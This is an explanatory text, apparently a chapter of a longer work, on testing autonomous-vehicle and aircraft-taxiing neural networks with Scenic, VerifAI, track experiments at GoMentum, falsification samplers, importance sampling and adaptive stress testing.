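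The researchers also found, without a search, that the network did worse when cars partly hid other cars. They trained SqueezeDet on 5,000 images from a collection called Driving in the Matrix, whose makers took screenshots while the game's own drivers drove around. Precision was 72.9% on images from that collection and 62.8% on images of overlapping cars generated by a short Scenic program. The researchers then replaced 250 of the 5,000 training images (5%) with images of overlapping cars and repeated the training eight times with different random selections.

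Precision on overlapping cars rose from 62.8% to 68.9%, and on the original collection it stayed at 73.1%. The reported spread between training runs was 6.1 points before the change and 3.2 after. If these are standard deviations, the gain is about 2.5 times its standard error, so it is probably real. Average precision, a different measure that accounts for confidence scores, rose from 61.7% to 65.8% with much smaller spreads. The variation in precision between runs makes the 4.5 points from close cars less certain, since the paper gives no spread for them.

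A cleaner comparison used 1,000 training images, all from Scenic programs with two cars. When 30% of them came from the program for overlapping cars, recall on overlapping cars rose from 82.1% to 90.1%, and scores on ordinary two-car images did not fall. The overlapping images mainly helped the network find hidden cars, whereas in the first version they mainly made its boxes more accurate. Training on the same hard case can therefore correct different errors, depending on the rest of the training set.

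### A shadow on the runway

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) applied the same approach to a network used for steering, whereas SqueezeDet only labeled pictures. The network was part of TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system for taxiing an aircraft along a runway. It used pictures from a camera on the right wing to estimate how far the plane was to the left or right of the centerline and at what angle it was pointing. A hand-written controller turned these two numbers into steering.

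Boeing required the plane to stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline. Many tests started the plane up to 8 meters away, so in those tests the researchers required it only to come within 1.5 meters in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. Boeing gave the Berkeley team the network without telling them which images had trained it, so they could not aim their tests at known gaps in the training data.

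A Scenic program set six parameters in the flight simulator X-Plane:

- the plane's starting point along the runway, up to 2,000 meters down it
- its starting point across the runway, up to 8 meters either side of the centerline
- its heading, up to 30 degrees off
- the time of day, from 6 am to 6 pm
- one of six cloud types
- the amount of rain

In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met the specification only 55.2% of the time, and in 9.1% of runs the plane left the runway.

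Each run drew new values for all the parameters, so the researchers could group the same runs by any one parameter or by two at once. At 8 am, TaxiNet did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky. At 2 pm, it did worse under the clear sky. A tester who had compared skies only in the morning would have concluded that clear weather was safe. But the program allowed rain only with certain cloud types, so comparing cloud types also partly compares wet and dry runs.

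Sorting the runs by starting point showed a sharp failure between about 1,350 and 1,500 meters, where the plane veered off the runway altogether. It failed there because another runway crosses at that point and hides both the centerline and the edge markings. Dim light was a plausible cause of the early-morning failures. Both explanations are based on inspecting the images and the airport map.

The failures on clear afternoons were harder to explain, because the pictures were bright and TaxiNet did very well at noon, when they were brightest. The researchers noticed that the plane's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon, and that clouds made it much fainter. To test whether the shadow was the cause, they kept the plane's position and the clear sky fixed, varied only the time of day, and ran the simulations with and without shadows. Without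 shadows, the strong afternoon swings in performance disappeared.

This is better evidence than any of the nine SqueezeDet variants provides, because the simulator can remove the shadow without moving the sun. On a real runway, the shadow changes with the sun's position, so their effects are confounded. The switch removed every shadow, including any from other objects, but on an open runway the plane's own shadow is the obvious candidate for the cause.

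They also used the simulator to find which part of the system was at fault. They repeated the failed tests with the plane's true position and angle in place of the network's estimates. The controller met the specification every time, so the network's errors had caused all the failures.

### What the diagnosis added to the repair

The researchers retrained the network on new sets of images, each the same size as the original.

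| Training images | Runs that met the specification | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random images from the general program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread images from the general program | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images of the runway's start and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the general program, which varied position, light and weather widely. It removed the dependence on clouds and time of day without using the finding about shadows. The diagnosis of the crossing added 3 points. After that last step, the plane rarely left the runway at the crossing but still typically strayed several meters from the centerline, and performance on the rest of the runway got worse.

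Training further on the known weakness could even make the network worse. The researchers took the network that met the specification in 82% of runs and continued training it with 20% more images. The figure rose to 85% when the added images came from the general program and fell to 73% when they showed the crossing. Extra images of the hard case had not hurt SqueezeDet's performance elsewhere, but testers cannot count on that result with other networks. Fremont and colleagues call the remaining 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was a prototype that Boeing never meant to deploy.

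### Recent tools for the same task

In both studies, people looked at the images and guessed which features to vary. *SPHINX* (2026) automates this step for driving policies and works in the reverse order, starting with a description of a policy's failure. From this description, a language model plans the road, the other road users, their timing and the weather. The method turns the plan into a program, for example in Scenic or as a script for CARLA, discards scenarios that do not load or that break off early, and uses the rest to improve the policy. A wrong description could steer all the later scenarios toward the wrong feature. Fremont and colleagues could correct their first impression because they tested variants in rounds.

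Hand-picked variants are also limited to features somebody thought of. Even when the SqueezeDet car could be at any position and angle, precision reached only 67.5%, well below the 83.1% on general images, although those often contained several cars. Something the program held fixed still mattered. It may have been the car's model or color, or the light or weather, which none of the nine descriptions includes.

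*SeFaR* (2026) addresses this gap for vision networks in general. The user supplies a hierarchy of features, and a diffusion model generates realistic variants of an image. The method then identifies the features that best explain the failures and looks for features that the user left out. It does not need a simulator, but a diffusion model prompted to add rain may also change other things, which would confound the effect of the rain.

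Such tests also do not show whether the cause found in a simulator is the cause on a real road. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) examines models that describe the inside of a car, and checks failures found in simulated scenes by rebuilding the scenes in reality. It also measures how much the failures differ from one another, because a search may return many that differ only in the angle of a suitcase.

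*C-DFF* (2026) compares which parts of the scene decide a driving network's output in paired real and synthetic images. A network may give the same answer for both images while relying on the road surface in one and on a vehicle in the other. A tester who compared only the outputs would miss this difference, and a feature traced in the simulator could be the wrong one to fix.

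## A hesitating pedestrian in simulation and on a test track

A tester can find out whether a physical car repeats a simulated failure by staging the same encounter on a closed track. When Fremont and colleagues did this for *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, eight people needed half a day to set up one encounter and another half day for about 25 runs, so they used simulation to choose a handful of tests. They then compared the results in simulation and on the track.

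The researchers came from Berkeley, LG Electronics (which makes the LGSVL simulator) and a regional branch of the American motoring association AAA. They worked at GoMentum Station in Concord, California, a closed site with 19 miles of road and 48 intersections.

### A copy of the track

To build a digital copy of part of the site, they drove around it collecting photographs and laser scans. They turned the scans into a three-dimensional model of the road surface, curbs, signs and buildings, and covered the model with the photographs. The simulated car and the real one used the same detailed road maps.

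The system under test was Apollo 3.5, a January 2019 version of the open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. On the track, it drove a Lincoln MKZ sedan with a laser scanner, three cameras and satellite positioning accurate to about 2 cm.

In the scenario, the ego vehicle turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops partway, and walks on. The Scenic program fixes where both of them start and has the pedestrian walk in a straight line at 1 m/s. It draws three parameters uniformly:

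- the delay before the pedestrian sets off, from 7 to 15 seconds
- the distance the pedestrian walks before stopping, from 4 to 7 meters
- the length of the pause, from 1 to 3 seconds

The specification requires the center of the car to stay more than 2.5 meters from the center of the pedestrian. The Lincoln's center is 2.1 meters from its front bumper and 0.95 meters from its side, so the rule requires only 0.4 meters between the pedestrian's center and the bumper but 1.55 meters beside the doors. A run can therefore violate the rule without much danger if the pedestrian passes beside the car.

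### A trigger that could not measure distance

The researchers originally wanted the pedestrian to set off when the car came within a certain distance. On the track, the pedestrian was a dummy on a platform pulled by a motor and pulley. The manufacturer confirmed that the platform could not start automatically at a set distance, and people starting it by hand could not judge the distance accurately enough. The researchers therefore used a delay from the moment the car began to move. A person watched a countdown and started the platform when it ran out.

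They changed the Scenic program to match, because a parameter is useful for comparing simulation with reality only if the tester can set it in both. The drawback is that small differences in how the car drives, or in when someone presses the button, now change the encounter. With a distance trigger, a car that pulls away slowly still meets the pedestrian at roughly the same point, but with a delay, the pedestrian walks a meter farther for every second the car is late.

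### Choosing seven tests

VerifAI, the Berkeley search toolkit, sampled and simulated 1,294 concrete cases, and 2% of them, about 26, violated the rule. That share depends on the ranges the researchers chose, so it is not an estimate of how often Apollo would come too close to real pedestrians.

A plot of the robustness value against the delay and the walking distance showed one main cluster of unsafe cases, toward the shorter delays and walks. Others occurred at long delays, but the researchers left them out because the track equipment made them harder to stage. They chose two failing cases (F), three marginal ones (M) and two safe ones (S). The marginal cases were safe, but so close to failing cases in the parameter space that a small error in staging could turn them into failures.

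| Case | Delay | Walk before stopping | Pause | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distance in each track run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 10.54 s | 4.50 m | 2.67 s | 2.23 m | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 m |
| F2 | 11.53 s | 4.24 m | 2.93 s | 1.91 m | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 m |
| M1 | 8.50 s | 4.23 m | 2.13 s | 4.05 m | 7.20, 7.89 m |
| M2 | 8.77 s | 5.02 m | 1.96 s | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 m |
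| M3 | 9.97 s | 4.92 m | 1.03 s | 5.85 m | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 m |
| S1 | 7.64 s | 6.88 m | 2.85 s | 5.45 m | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 m |
| S2 | 8.39 s | 6.33 m | 2.50 s | 5.95 m | 6.36, 9.00 m |

### What 23 track runs can support

Five of the eight runs of the failing cases violated the rule, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of the other cases, 14 satisfied the rule, and the first run of M3 violated it in a very near miss. In simulation, the car had kept farther from the pedestrian in M3 than in S1, one of the safe cases. A tester who looked only at this margin would have considered M3 one of the safest tests, but its position near failing cases was a better warning.

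*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes false alarms, where a system fails in simulation but not in reality, from false confidence, where it passes in simulation but fails in reality. By these definitions, the GoMentum tests produced three false alarms in eight runs and one case of false confidence in 15. False confidence is the more dangerous error, because a tester who trusts the simulation has no reason to repeat the test on a track.

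Fremont and colleagues report these results as 62.5% and 93.3%, without intervals. The exact 95% binomial interval is about 24% to 91% for the rate of unsafe runs among the failing cases, and about 68% to 99.8% for the rate of safe runs among the others. The data are therefore consistent with most simulated failures not recurring on the track, and also with almost a third of track runs being unsafe in cases the simulator found safe.

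If both groups had been equally dangerous, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. That calculation treats the 23 runs as independent, which is a generous assumption because they come from only seven cases. One of the ten runs of marginal cases was unsafe, as were none of the five runs of safe cases, and this is too little data to tell whether the marginal cases were riskier. In one run of S1, the car came within 0.29 meters of violating the rule.

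### Why the car came too close

The researchers replayed the track recordings in Dreamview, a tool that displays what Apollo detected, predicted and planned. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. The car braked at first but then crept forward several times while the pedestrian dummy stood still, and finally hit it. In another run, Apollo detected the pedestrian but predicted that he would walk around the car, so it treated moving forward as safe. In the other four unsafe runs, including the M3 run, the planner switched back and forth between yielding to the pedestrian and going first.

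Fremont and colleagues call these causes hypotheses. They did not remove a suspected fault and repeat the run, as the Berkeley group did with the shadow on the runway, and they diagnosed only the track runs. A case can fail in simulation and on the track for different reasons. Even on the track, the two unsafe runs of F1 had different causes, one in perception and one in planning. An engineer who fixed the planner after seeing F1 fail in simulation might not have fixed the cause of the actual collision.

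The closest distance is also a poor guide to severity. The centers were 2.06 meters apart in the collision, but they came within 1.58 meters without contact in one run of F2.

### How far apart the real and simulated runs were

Some of the differences between simulation and the track came from the staging, such as errors in the car's starting position or in the moment someone released the dummy. Others came from the simulator's physics, its sparser laser scans, or the different computers that ran Apollo. To remove the staging errors, the researchers took the four track runs with accurate position records and simulated each one again with the delay, walking distance and pause that had occurred on the track. They repeated each simulation five times with identical settings.

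They measured the gap between trajectories in two ways. The Skorokhod distance stretches or compresses the clock of one run to match the other. It scores each such matching by the larger of the biggest time shift, in seconds, and the biggest remaining gap in position, in meters, and the distance is the lowest score any matching achieves. It therefore reflects the worst moment of the run. Dynamic time warping also matches moments in the two runs, but it averages the gaps, so a brief deviation hardly affects it.

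| Track run | Skorokhod, track to simulation | Skorokhod, between simulations | Time warping, track to simulation | Time warping, between simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, run 2 | 5.85 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 0.17 |
| S3, run 3 | 5.05 | 2.83 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| F1, run 1 (collision) | 10.88 | 3.67 | 1.39 | 0.37 |
| F1, run 3 | 5.08 | 3.29 | 0.90 | 0.26 |

(None of the seven cases has the label S3, so that label is probably a slip.)

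The simulated car stayed within a meter or so of the real one by the averaged measure. The worst-moment measure matters more for a safety guarantee, because the real run must satisfy the rule if the simulated run satisfies it by more than the largest possible difference between the two. But the smallest worst-moment difference in the table is 5.05, and the largest margin in simulation among the seven cases was 3.45 meters, in S2. Fremont and colleagues therefore say their simulator was not accurate enough to give guarantees about the real car.

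The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope well. Apollo did not drive from the real car's starting position in the simulator, so the researchers moved that position slightly.

### The same test five times

The LGSVL simulator is deterministic, so the same commands always produce the same motion. The five simulations of one case still differed, by 3.67 on the Skorokhod measure for the collision run. Fremont and colleagues conclude that the variation came either from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator, which did not synchronize the two. Chance and colleagues moved cars along fixed paths in their study of CARLA, so driving software could not add such variation.

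*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026), a paper on simplifying failing tests, gives a clearer example. The simulated building is deterministic, but the elevator controller assigns cars to passengers with a genetic algorithm and can make different assignments each time.

A simulator can add randomness of its own. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study by Osikowicz and colleagues in which one-third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA were potentially flaky, meaning the same test may pass on one run and fail on the next. They attributed this to unintended randomness in the simulator, for example from bugs and the rendering engine. According to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), two runs with the same settings may also have different traffic, which can be hard to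 notice because CARLA does not record how many of the requested vehicles and pedestrians it placed.

The spread in a flaky test's results can be informative, though testers often discard such tests. F1 ended in a collision on one track run and with a gap of more than 6 meters on another. A single run could have given either result, but four runs showed that the outcome depended on small differences. Fremont and colleagues suggest that a large spread may mean the driving software is too sensitive to such differences, while cases with a small spread are more likely to turn out the same way on the track.

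Part of the spread on the track came from the hand-operated trigger and the starting position, so Apollo did not cause all of it. Repeated simulations with identical settings remove those causes. If the simulator is deterministic and waits for the driving software at every step, any remaining variation comes from the software.

Catching rare failures this way takes a lot of track time. For a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in one run out of ten, a tester needs 29 runs, or five to seven hours at GoMentum's 10 to 15 minutes per run.

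### What later studies measured

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality in testing automated driving. Of these, 132 compared simulated results directly with real ones or matched the two, but only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and eight gave a pass/fail or disengagement rate. The reviewers ask for more paired tests that report the full table of agreements and disagreements.

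In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) ran paired tests of two driving systems on a small model car indoors. One system used a laser-type depth sensor and separate modules for perception, planning and control. The other was a single neural network trained on camera images from the real car. They tested in pure simulation, and also drove the real car on fully simulated sensor data and in "mixed reality," where they drew virtual obstacles into the real sensor data. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

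| System and course | Real car | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, hard course | 4 of 8 failed | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Neural network, hard course | 0 of 5 failed | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Neural network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 failed | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |

The simulator was wrong in both directions, even for the same neural network. When the researchers gave the modular system the obstacles' true positions, it completed all eight runs both in simulation and on the real car. Its failures on the real car therefore came from perception, which the simulator's clean sensor data had made too easy. The samples are small and the car is a toy, but the result fits reports from practitioners at several companies in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) that a simulator good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for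 testing perception.

Simulated and real results can agree much more closely on averages. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared real drives at 138 intersections and on 75 stretches of curved road with simulations reconstructed from recordings of those drives. The correlation between real and simulated values was above 0.9 for both the closest distance to another vehicle and the average deviation from the lane center. The paper uses this correlation to estimate real performance from fewer drives. Its method starts with the average from the real drives, then adjusts it according to whether the simulator scored the driven scenes better or worse than a larger set of scenes.

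With n real drives, k additional simulations and a correlation of r, the adjustment multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − r²k/(k + n). For the distance at intersections, 138 real drives and 781 additional simulations gave an estimate about as precise as 807 real drives alone would. The method reduced the variance by almost nothing for a four-legged robot, where the correlation was 0.07. The researchers say the method covers only average performance, not rare failures. High correlation is also easier to achieve when each simulation starts from a recording of the drive it has to match, whereas the tests at GoMentum began in the simulator.

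How well a simulator matches reality also depends on what is measured. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares simulated and real stunt driving, including fast reversing turns. Geometric measures carried over directly, but the simulator gave 3.5 to 11 times the real peak sideways acceleration and only about a tenth of the real body roll. The simulated car reached 12.8 m/s and the real one 5.6 m/s. On the same curve, that difference in speed alone would produce about five times the sideways acceleration, but it cannot explain why the simulated car rolled less. A rule about distance, like the one at GoMentum, is therefore likely to carry over to a real car better than a rule about acceleration or roll.

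## A red-light runner in CARLA and the search for failures

At GoMentum, about 2% of the simulated cases violated the distance rule. In a CARLA experiment, Fremont and colleagues saw violations in about a fifth of the runs. In that experiment, the ego vehicle approaches an intersection to turn right, and its light turns green. A car on the crossing road runs the red light, and the ego vehicle has to yield or finish the turn ahead of it.

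The system under test was an example agent that comes with CARLA. It plans and steers but has no perception component, so its mistakes cannot come from a misread image. The Scenic program varied three parameters:

- the distance between the two cars at which the light turns green, uniformly from 10 to 30 meters
- the speed of the crossing car, uniformly from 5 to 12 m/s
- the intersection, which Scenic chose at random from the four-way intersections on the map

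The specification required the cars to stay more than 5 meters apart. The researchers ran 2,000 simulations on each of two CARLA maps, and the agent violated the rule in about 21% of them on one map and 17% on the other.

Most violations occurred when the cars were 15 to 25 meters apart as the light turned green. The journal version of the paper by Fremont and colleagues gives the range of this distance as 10 to 30 meters (the preprint's range of 10 to 20 does not fit the result). About half the violations would therefore fall between 15 and 25 meters even if the distance made no difference, and the paper does not give the exact share. But the plots for both maps look similar, and Fremont and colleagues conclude that this distance was the dominant factor. This is probably because of timing. If the light changes late, the other car is already passing when the ego vehicle starts its turn, and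 if it changes early, the ego vehicle goes first.

The agent also failed most often at intersections where the roads had four lanes and the turning radius was about 6.5 meters. In further tests at such intersections, the two cars often merged into the same lane at the same moment. As at GoMentum, some of the violations may have been harmless, because the rule measures the distance between the cars' centers, and two cars side by side in lanes 3.5 meters wide also violate it.

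Because the program drew its parameters uniformly, 21%, give or take 2 points, is a fair estimate of how often the agent breaks the rule in this program's runs. Like the GoMentum figure, it does not apply to real roads, where few cars run red lights. A tester who only needs failures, not a rate, can find them faster with a different sampler.

### How VerifAI chooses the next run

Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, divide samplers into passive ones, which ignore earlier results, and active ones, which use them.

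Uniform sampling covers the whole parameter space evenly, but it finds rare failures slowly because it doesn't use the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. If 0.1% of the space leads to a violation, a tester needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one, which takes about two days at a minute per run.

The Halton sequence, which spread the Paracosm tests evenly, is also passive. Its values for the first parameter come from writing the run number in binary and reversing the digits behind the point, which gives 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 and so on. The same method in base 3 gives 1/3, 2/3, 1/9, 4/9 and so on for the second parameter. In the CARLA experiment, the first four runs would turn the light green at 20, 15, 25 and 12.5 meters, with the crossing car at 7.3, 9.7, 5.8 and 8.1 m/s. Each new run falls into a gap between earlier ones, whether or not those runs failed.

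In Scenic, a tester hands a parameter over to VerifAI by writing `VerifaiRange` in place of `Range`. VerifAI then uses the Halton sequence unless the program selects another sampler, such as cross-entropy:

```
param verifaiSamplerType = 'ce'
speed = VerifaiRange(5, 12)
```

The cross-entropy method is active, and in its basic form it works like this:

1. Divide the range of each parameter into buckets (Scenic's default is five) and give each bucket the same probability.
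2. Simulate a batch of runs, picking a bucket for each parameter according to the probabilities and a random value inside that bucket.
3. Keep the runs with the worst scores, for example those that violated the rule.
4. Count how those runs are spread over the buckets, and move the probabilities part of the way toward that spread.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new probabilities.

Here is an invented first batch of 100 runs for the distance at which the light turns green. Each new probability is the average of the old probability and the share of the failures that occurred at those distances.

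| Distance | Runs | Failures | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–14 m | 20 | 0 | 20% | 10% |
| 14–18 m | 20 | 6 | 20% | 24% |
| 18–22 m | 20 | 9 | 20% | 31% |
| 22–26 m | 20 | 5 | 20% | 22% |
| 26–30 m | 20 | 1 | 20% | 12% |

If the failure rate within each bucket stays the same, about 28% of the next batch will fail, up from 21%, although the agent has not changed. Moving only halfway means the sampler still draws from the first bucket. Twenty runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%, and a sampler that stopped drawing from the bucket would miss any failures there.

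VerifAI can adjust the probabilities after every run, because Scenic gives it each run's score before the next draw. By default, Scenic reports a positive score for scenes that break a `require` condition, so rejected scenes don't shift the search. The tester can also start from uneven probabilities, such as a normal distribution centered on a value that has already caused problems.

The sampler keeps separate probabilities for each parameter, so it learns combinations poorly. If the agent fails only when the car is fast and the light turns green early, or when the car is slow and the light turns green late, each speed and each light timing may produce equally many failures. The probabilities then stay uniform, and the sampler keeps testing harmless combinations.

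Bayesian optimization can represent combinations of parameter values. It fits a statistical model to the robustness values measured so far and uses it to predict the value at each untested point, with an uncertainty. The sampler runs the next simulation where the prediction is low or the uncertainty is high, then refits the model. This suits slow simulations with few parameters, since refitting takes longer as runs accumulate. *D4+* (2025), a study of hostile driving maneuvers, used both Bayesian optimization and cross-entropy through Scenic and VerifAI. VerifAI's *Search Techniques* also lists simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a test and tends to keep those that bring it closer to a failure.

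Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, added a sampler based on the multi-armed bandit, the problem of a gambler who must divide his coins among slot machines with unknown odds. Each bucket is a machine, and a violation is a payout. The sampler computes a score for every bucket and picks the highest:

Q = m + √(2 ln t / T)

Here m is the share of the bucket's runs that violated the rule, T is the number of runs in the bucket, and t is the number of runs overall. After 100 runs, a bucket with 12 violations in 40 runs scores 0.30 + 0.48 = 0.78. A bucket with no violations in five runs scores 1.36, so the sampler tries it next. If that bucket still had no violations after about 16 runs in total, the first bucket would score higher again.

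Viswanadha and colleagues compared three samplers in CARLA on seven scenarios from a US government list of typical pre-crash situations. Each search lasted 30 minutes, with five simulations running in parallel. Cross-entropy found the most violations, the bandit sampler slightly fewer, and the Halton sequence the fewest. The researchers judged that the bandit sampler best balanced the number of failures with their variety, but they assessed variety by looking at a plot rather than measuring it.

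They also tried a harder search, with five other cars at an intersection and a separate 5-meter rule for each. When only a run that violated all five rules counted as a failure, cross-entropy found none, probably because it got no credit for violating three or four. The bandit sampler did get partial credit, and with parallel simulations and a priority order for the rules, it found runs that violated all five.

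### An orange car behind the traffic cones

Dreossi and colleagues used active samplers to test a simulated car that had to steer around a broken-down car and traffic cones. A neural network based on SqueezeDet estimated the distance to the cones, and the simulated car changed lanes when the estimate fell below 15 meters. The search could vary the position and heading of every object, the color of the broken-down car, and the simulated car's speed and reaction time. In one scene it found, the broken-down car was orange and the network failed to detect the cones in front of it, so the simulated car changed lanes too late and crashed.

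Color is a good guess for the cause, since traffic cones are orange too, but the tester would still have to repeat the scene with only the color changed.

VerifAI collects the failures in an error table, with a row for each failure and a column for each feature, and can pick out the values that recur most. But after an active search, a value may recur only because the sampler chose it often. If 80% of the runs had an orange car, about 80% of the failures would have one even if color made no difference. A tester should therefore compare the failures with the runs that passed.

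### From failures found to a failure rate

Dreossi and colleagues also tested a neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart, and it failed in 38 of 1,000 runs. In one place they describe the runs as randomly sampled, and in another as guided by the network's reward. If the runs were random, the network fails in about 3.8% of the parameter space they tested, but the true share could be much smaller if a search guided the runs.

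An invented example shows the size of the error. A driving agent has trouble when the other car's speed falls within a narrow band. On real roads, 1% of such encounters fall in the band, but the sampler has learned to put half of its runs there.

| | Speeds in the band | All other speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Natural probability | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Sampler's probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Runs | 100 | 100 |
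| Failures | 30 | 1 |
| Weight of each failure | 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 | 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98 |
| Weighted failures | 0.60 | 1.98 |

The agent failed in 31 of 200 runs, or 15.5%. To estimate the rate on real roads, the tester multiplies each failure by its natural probability divided by the sampler's probability. The weighted failures add up to 2.58, and 2.58 / 200 is 1.29%. Statisticians call this method importance sampling, and its general formula is

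failure rate ≈ (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where n is the number of runs, f(xᵢ) is 1 if run i failed and 0 if it passed, p is the natural probability of its parameter values, and q is the probability with which the sampler drew them. For continuous parameters, p and q are probability densities.

More than three-quarters of the estimate comes from the single failure outside the band. If that run had passed, the estimate would be 0.3%, and if one more run outside had failed, it would be 2.3%. The standard error is about 1 point, compared with 0.8 points for 200 runs drawn at natural frequencies, so this search made the estimate less precise. Most of the agent's failures on the road happen at ordinary speeds, because nearly all of the driving does, and the sampler drew too few runs at those speeds. Putting only about 5% of the runs in the band would have given the most precise estimate.

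The method works far better when it oversamples the region that contains nearly all the failures. If the agent never failed outside the band, the same 200 runs would be about as informative as 12,000 runs at natural frequencies.

Both results assume that the tester knows the natural probability. If the band really contains 3% of encounters instead of 1%, the estimate rises from 1.3% to 1.9%, and at 10% it rises to 3.9%. Reducing this error takes data about real traffic, not more simulations. The problem is worst for unusual behavior, because such data are scarce.

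The tester also needs to know q, the sampler's probability. A cross-entropy sampler has one for every run, but it changes during the search, so the tester must record it each time. Bayesian optimization and the bandit sampler usually choose the point or bucket with the best score, so there is no probability to divide by. Halton runs spread almost uniformly, so a tester can treat them as uniform. For this reason, Viswanadha and colleagues calculated confidence intervals only for Halton sampling. Parallel simulation made these intervals about half as wide, which they describe as doubling the coverage of the search space. But the narrower intervals only show a more precise estimate of the rate, which three to five times as many runs will produce. They don't measure how much of the space the runs reached.

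### Adaptive stress testing

A search that can move the other road users freely will almost always find a crash, because it can make an oncoming car swerve into the ego vehicle's lane at the last moment. Such a crash is of little use to an engineer, so *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) looks for the *most likely* failure, whereas falsification tools usually look for the lowest robustness value.

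Their method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. At each time step, the learner chooses disturbances, such as wind, sensor noise or the acceleration of a pedestrian. Its reward is the logarithm of the probability of those disturbances under a model of the environment. At the end of the run, the learner also receives a large bonus if there was a failure, or a penalty that grows with the distance by which the run missed one.

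Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely run that ends in failure earns the highest reward. One leap with a probability of 0.0001 lowers the reward by 9.2 points, while ten small steps with a probability of 0.5 each lower it by only 6.9 in total, so the learner learns to make a pedestrian drift rather than leap.

Many simulators don't expose their internal state, so Lee and colleagues let the learner choose only the seed for the simulator's random numbers at each step. Replaying the same seeds reproduces the failure. They used the method to test prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system that the US aviation authority was developing, by searching for near mid-air collisions. Another version runs two systems side by side and rewards the learner when one fails and the other doesn't. A developer could use this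 to find what a new software release has made worse.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles an hour. The car followed a simple driving model that ignored pedestrians until they were in the road. The search controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors. The paper compared Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of choices and extends the promising branches, with a neural network that learns which disturbances to choose.

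| Starting position | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, neural network | Who was to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the middle of the lane | 491 million | 0.8 million | Pedestrian |
| One pedestrian, 4 m from the middle of the lane | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | Car |
| Two pedestrians, one on each side | 1.61 billion | 1 million | Pedestrian |

The network found a more likely collision than tree search in all three cases. Koren and colleagues also write that it needed less than 1% as many simulator steps as tree search, but in the second case it needed 43% as many. The step counts for tree search are the average for a single search multiplied by 100, because the researchers thought it would take 100 searches to be confident in the result. In the second case, a single tree search took about 18,500 steps to find a collision, far fewer than the network used.

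Only the collision in the second case revealed a fault an engineer could fix, by making the car look for pedestrians beyond the curb. Koren and colleagues suggest counting only collisions the car is responsible for, but this requires a formal definition of blame. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, confirm that the method tends to find unavoidable failures and the same types of failure repeatedly. They added knowledge about driving to the reward and found more failures, of more varied types.

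The neural network also had practical drawbacks. It needed access to the simulator's internal state, and the tester had to start a new search for every starting position. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) developed a version to remove both limits.

Which failure is most likely depends on the probability model. Koren and colleagues assumed that pedestrians on average hold their course, with small random changes in acceleration, and left a more realistic model to future work. A child running after a ball would be almost impossible under that assumption. Finding the most likely failure also doesn't give the failure rate, because thousands of less likely failures may together be more probable.

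### Traffic trained to cause accidents

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) combines trained adversaries with importance sampling to estimate a crash rate. In its simulated traffic, the cars around the system under test mostly behave like ordinary drivers, but at certain moments one of them makes a dangerous maneuver. The method then weights the result by how probable that maneuver would have been in ordinary traffic.

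Such cars are hard to train because in nearly every moment of ordinary driving nothing dangerous can happen, so there is little to learn from. Feng and colleagues removed those moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together, a method they call dense reinforcement learning. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site, gives a driver running a red light as an example of the moments that remain.

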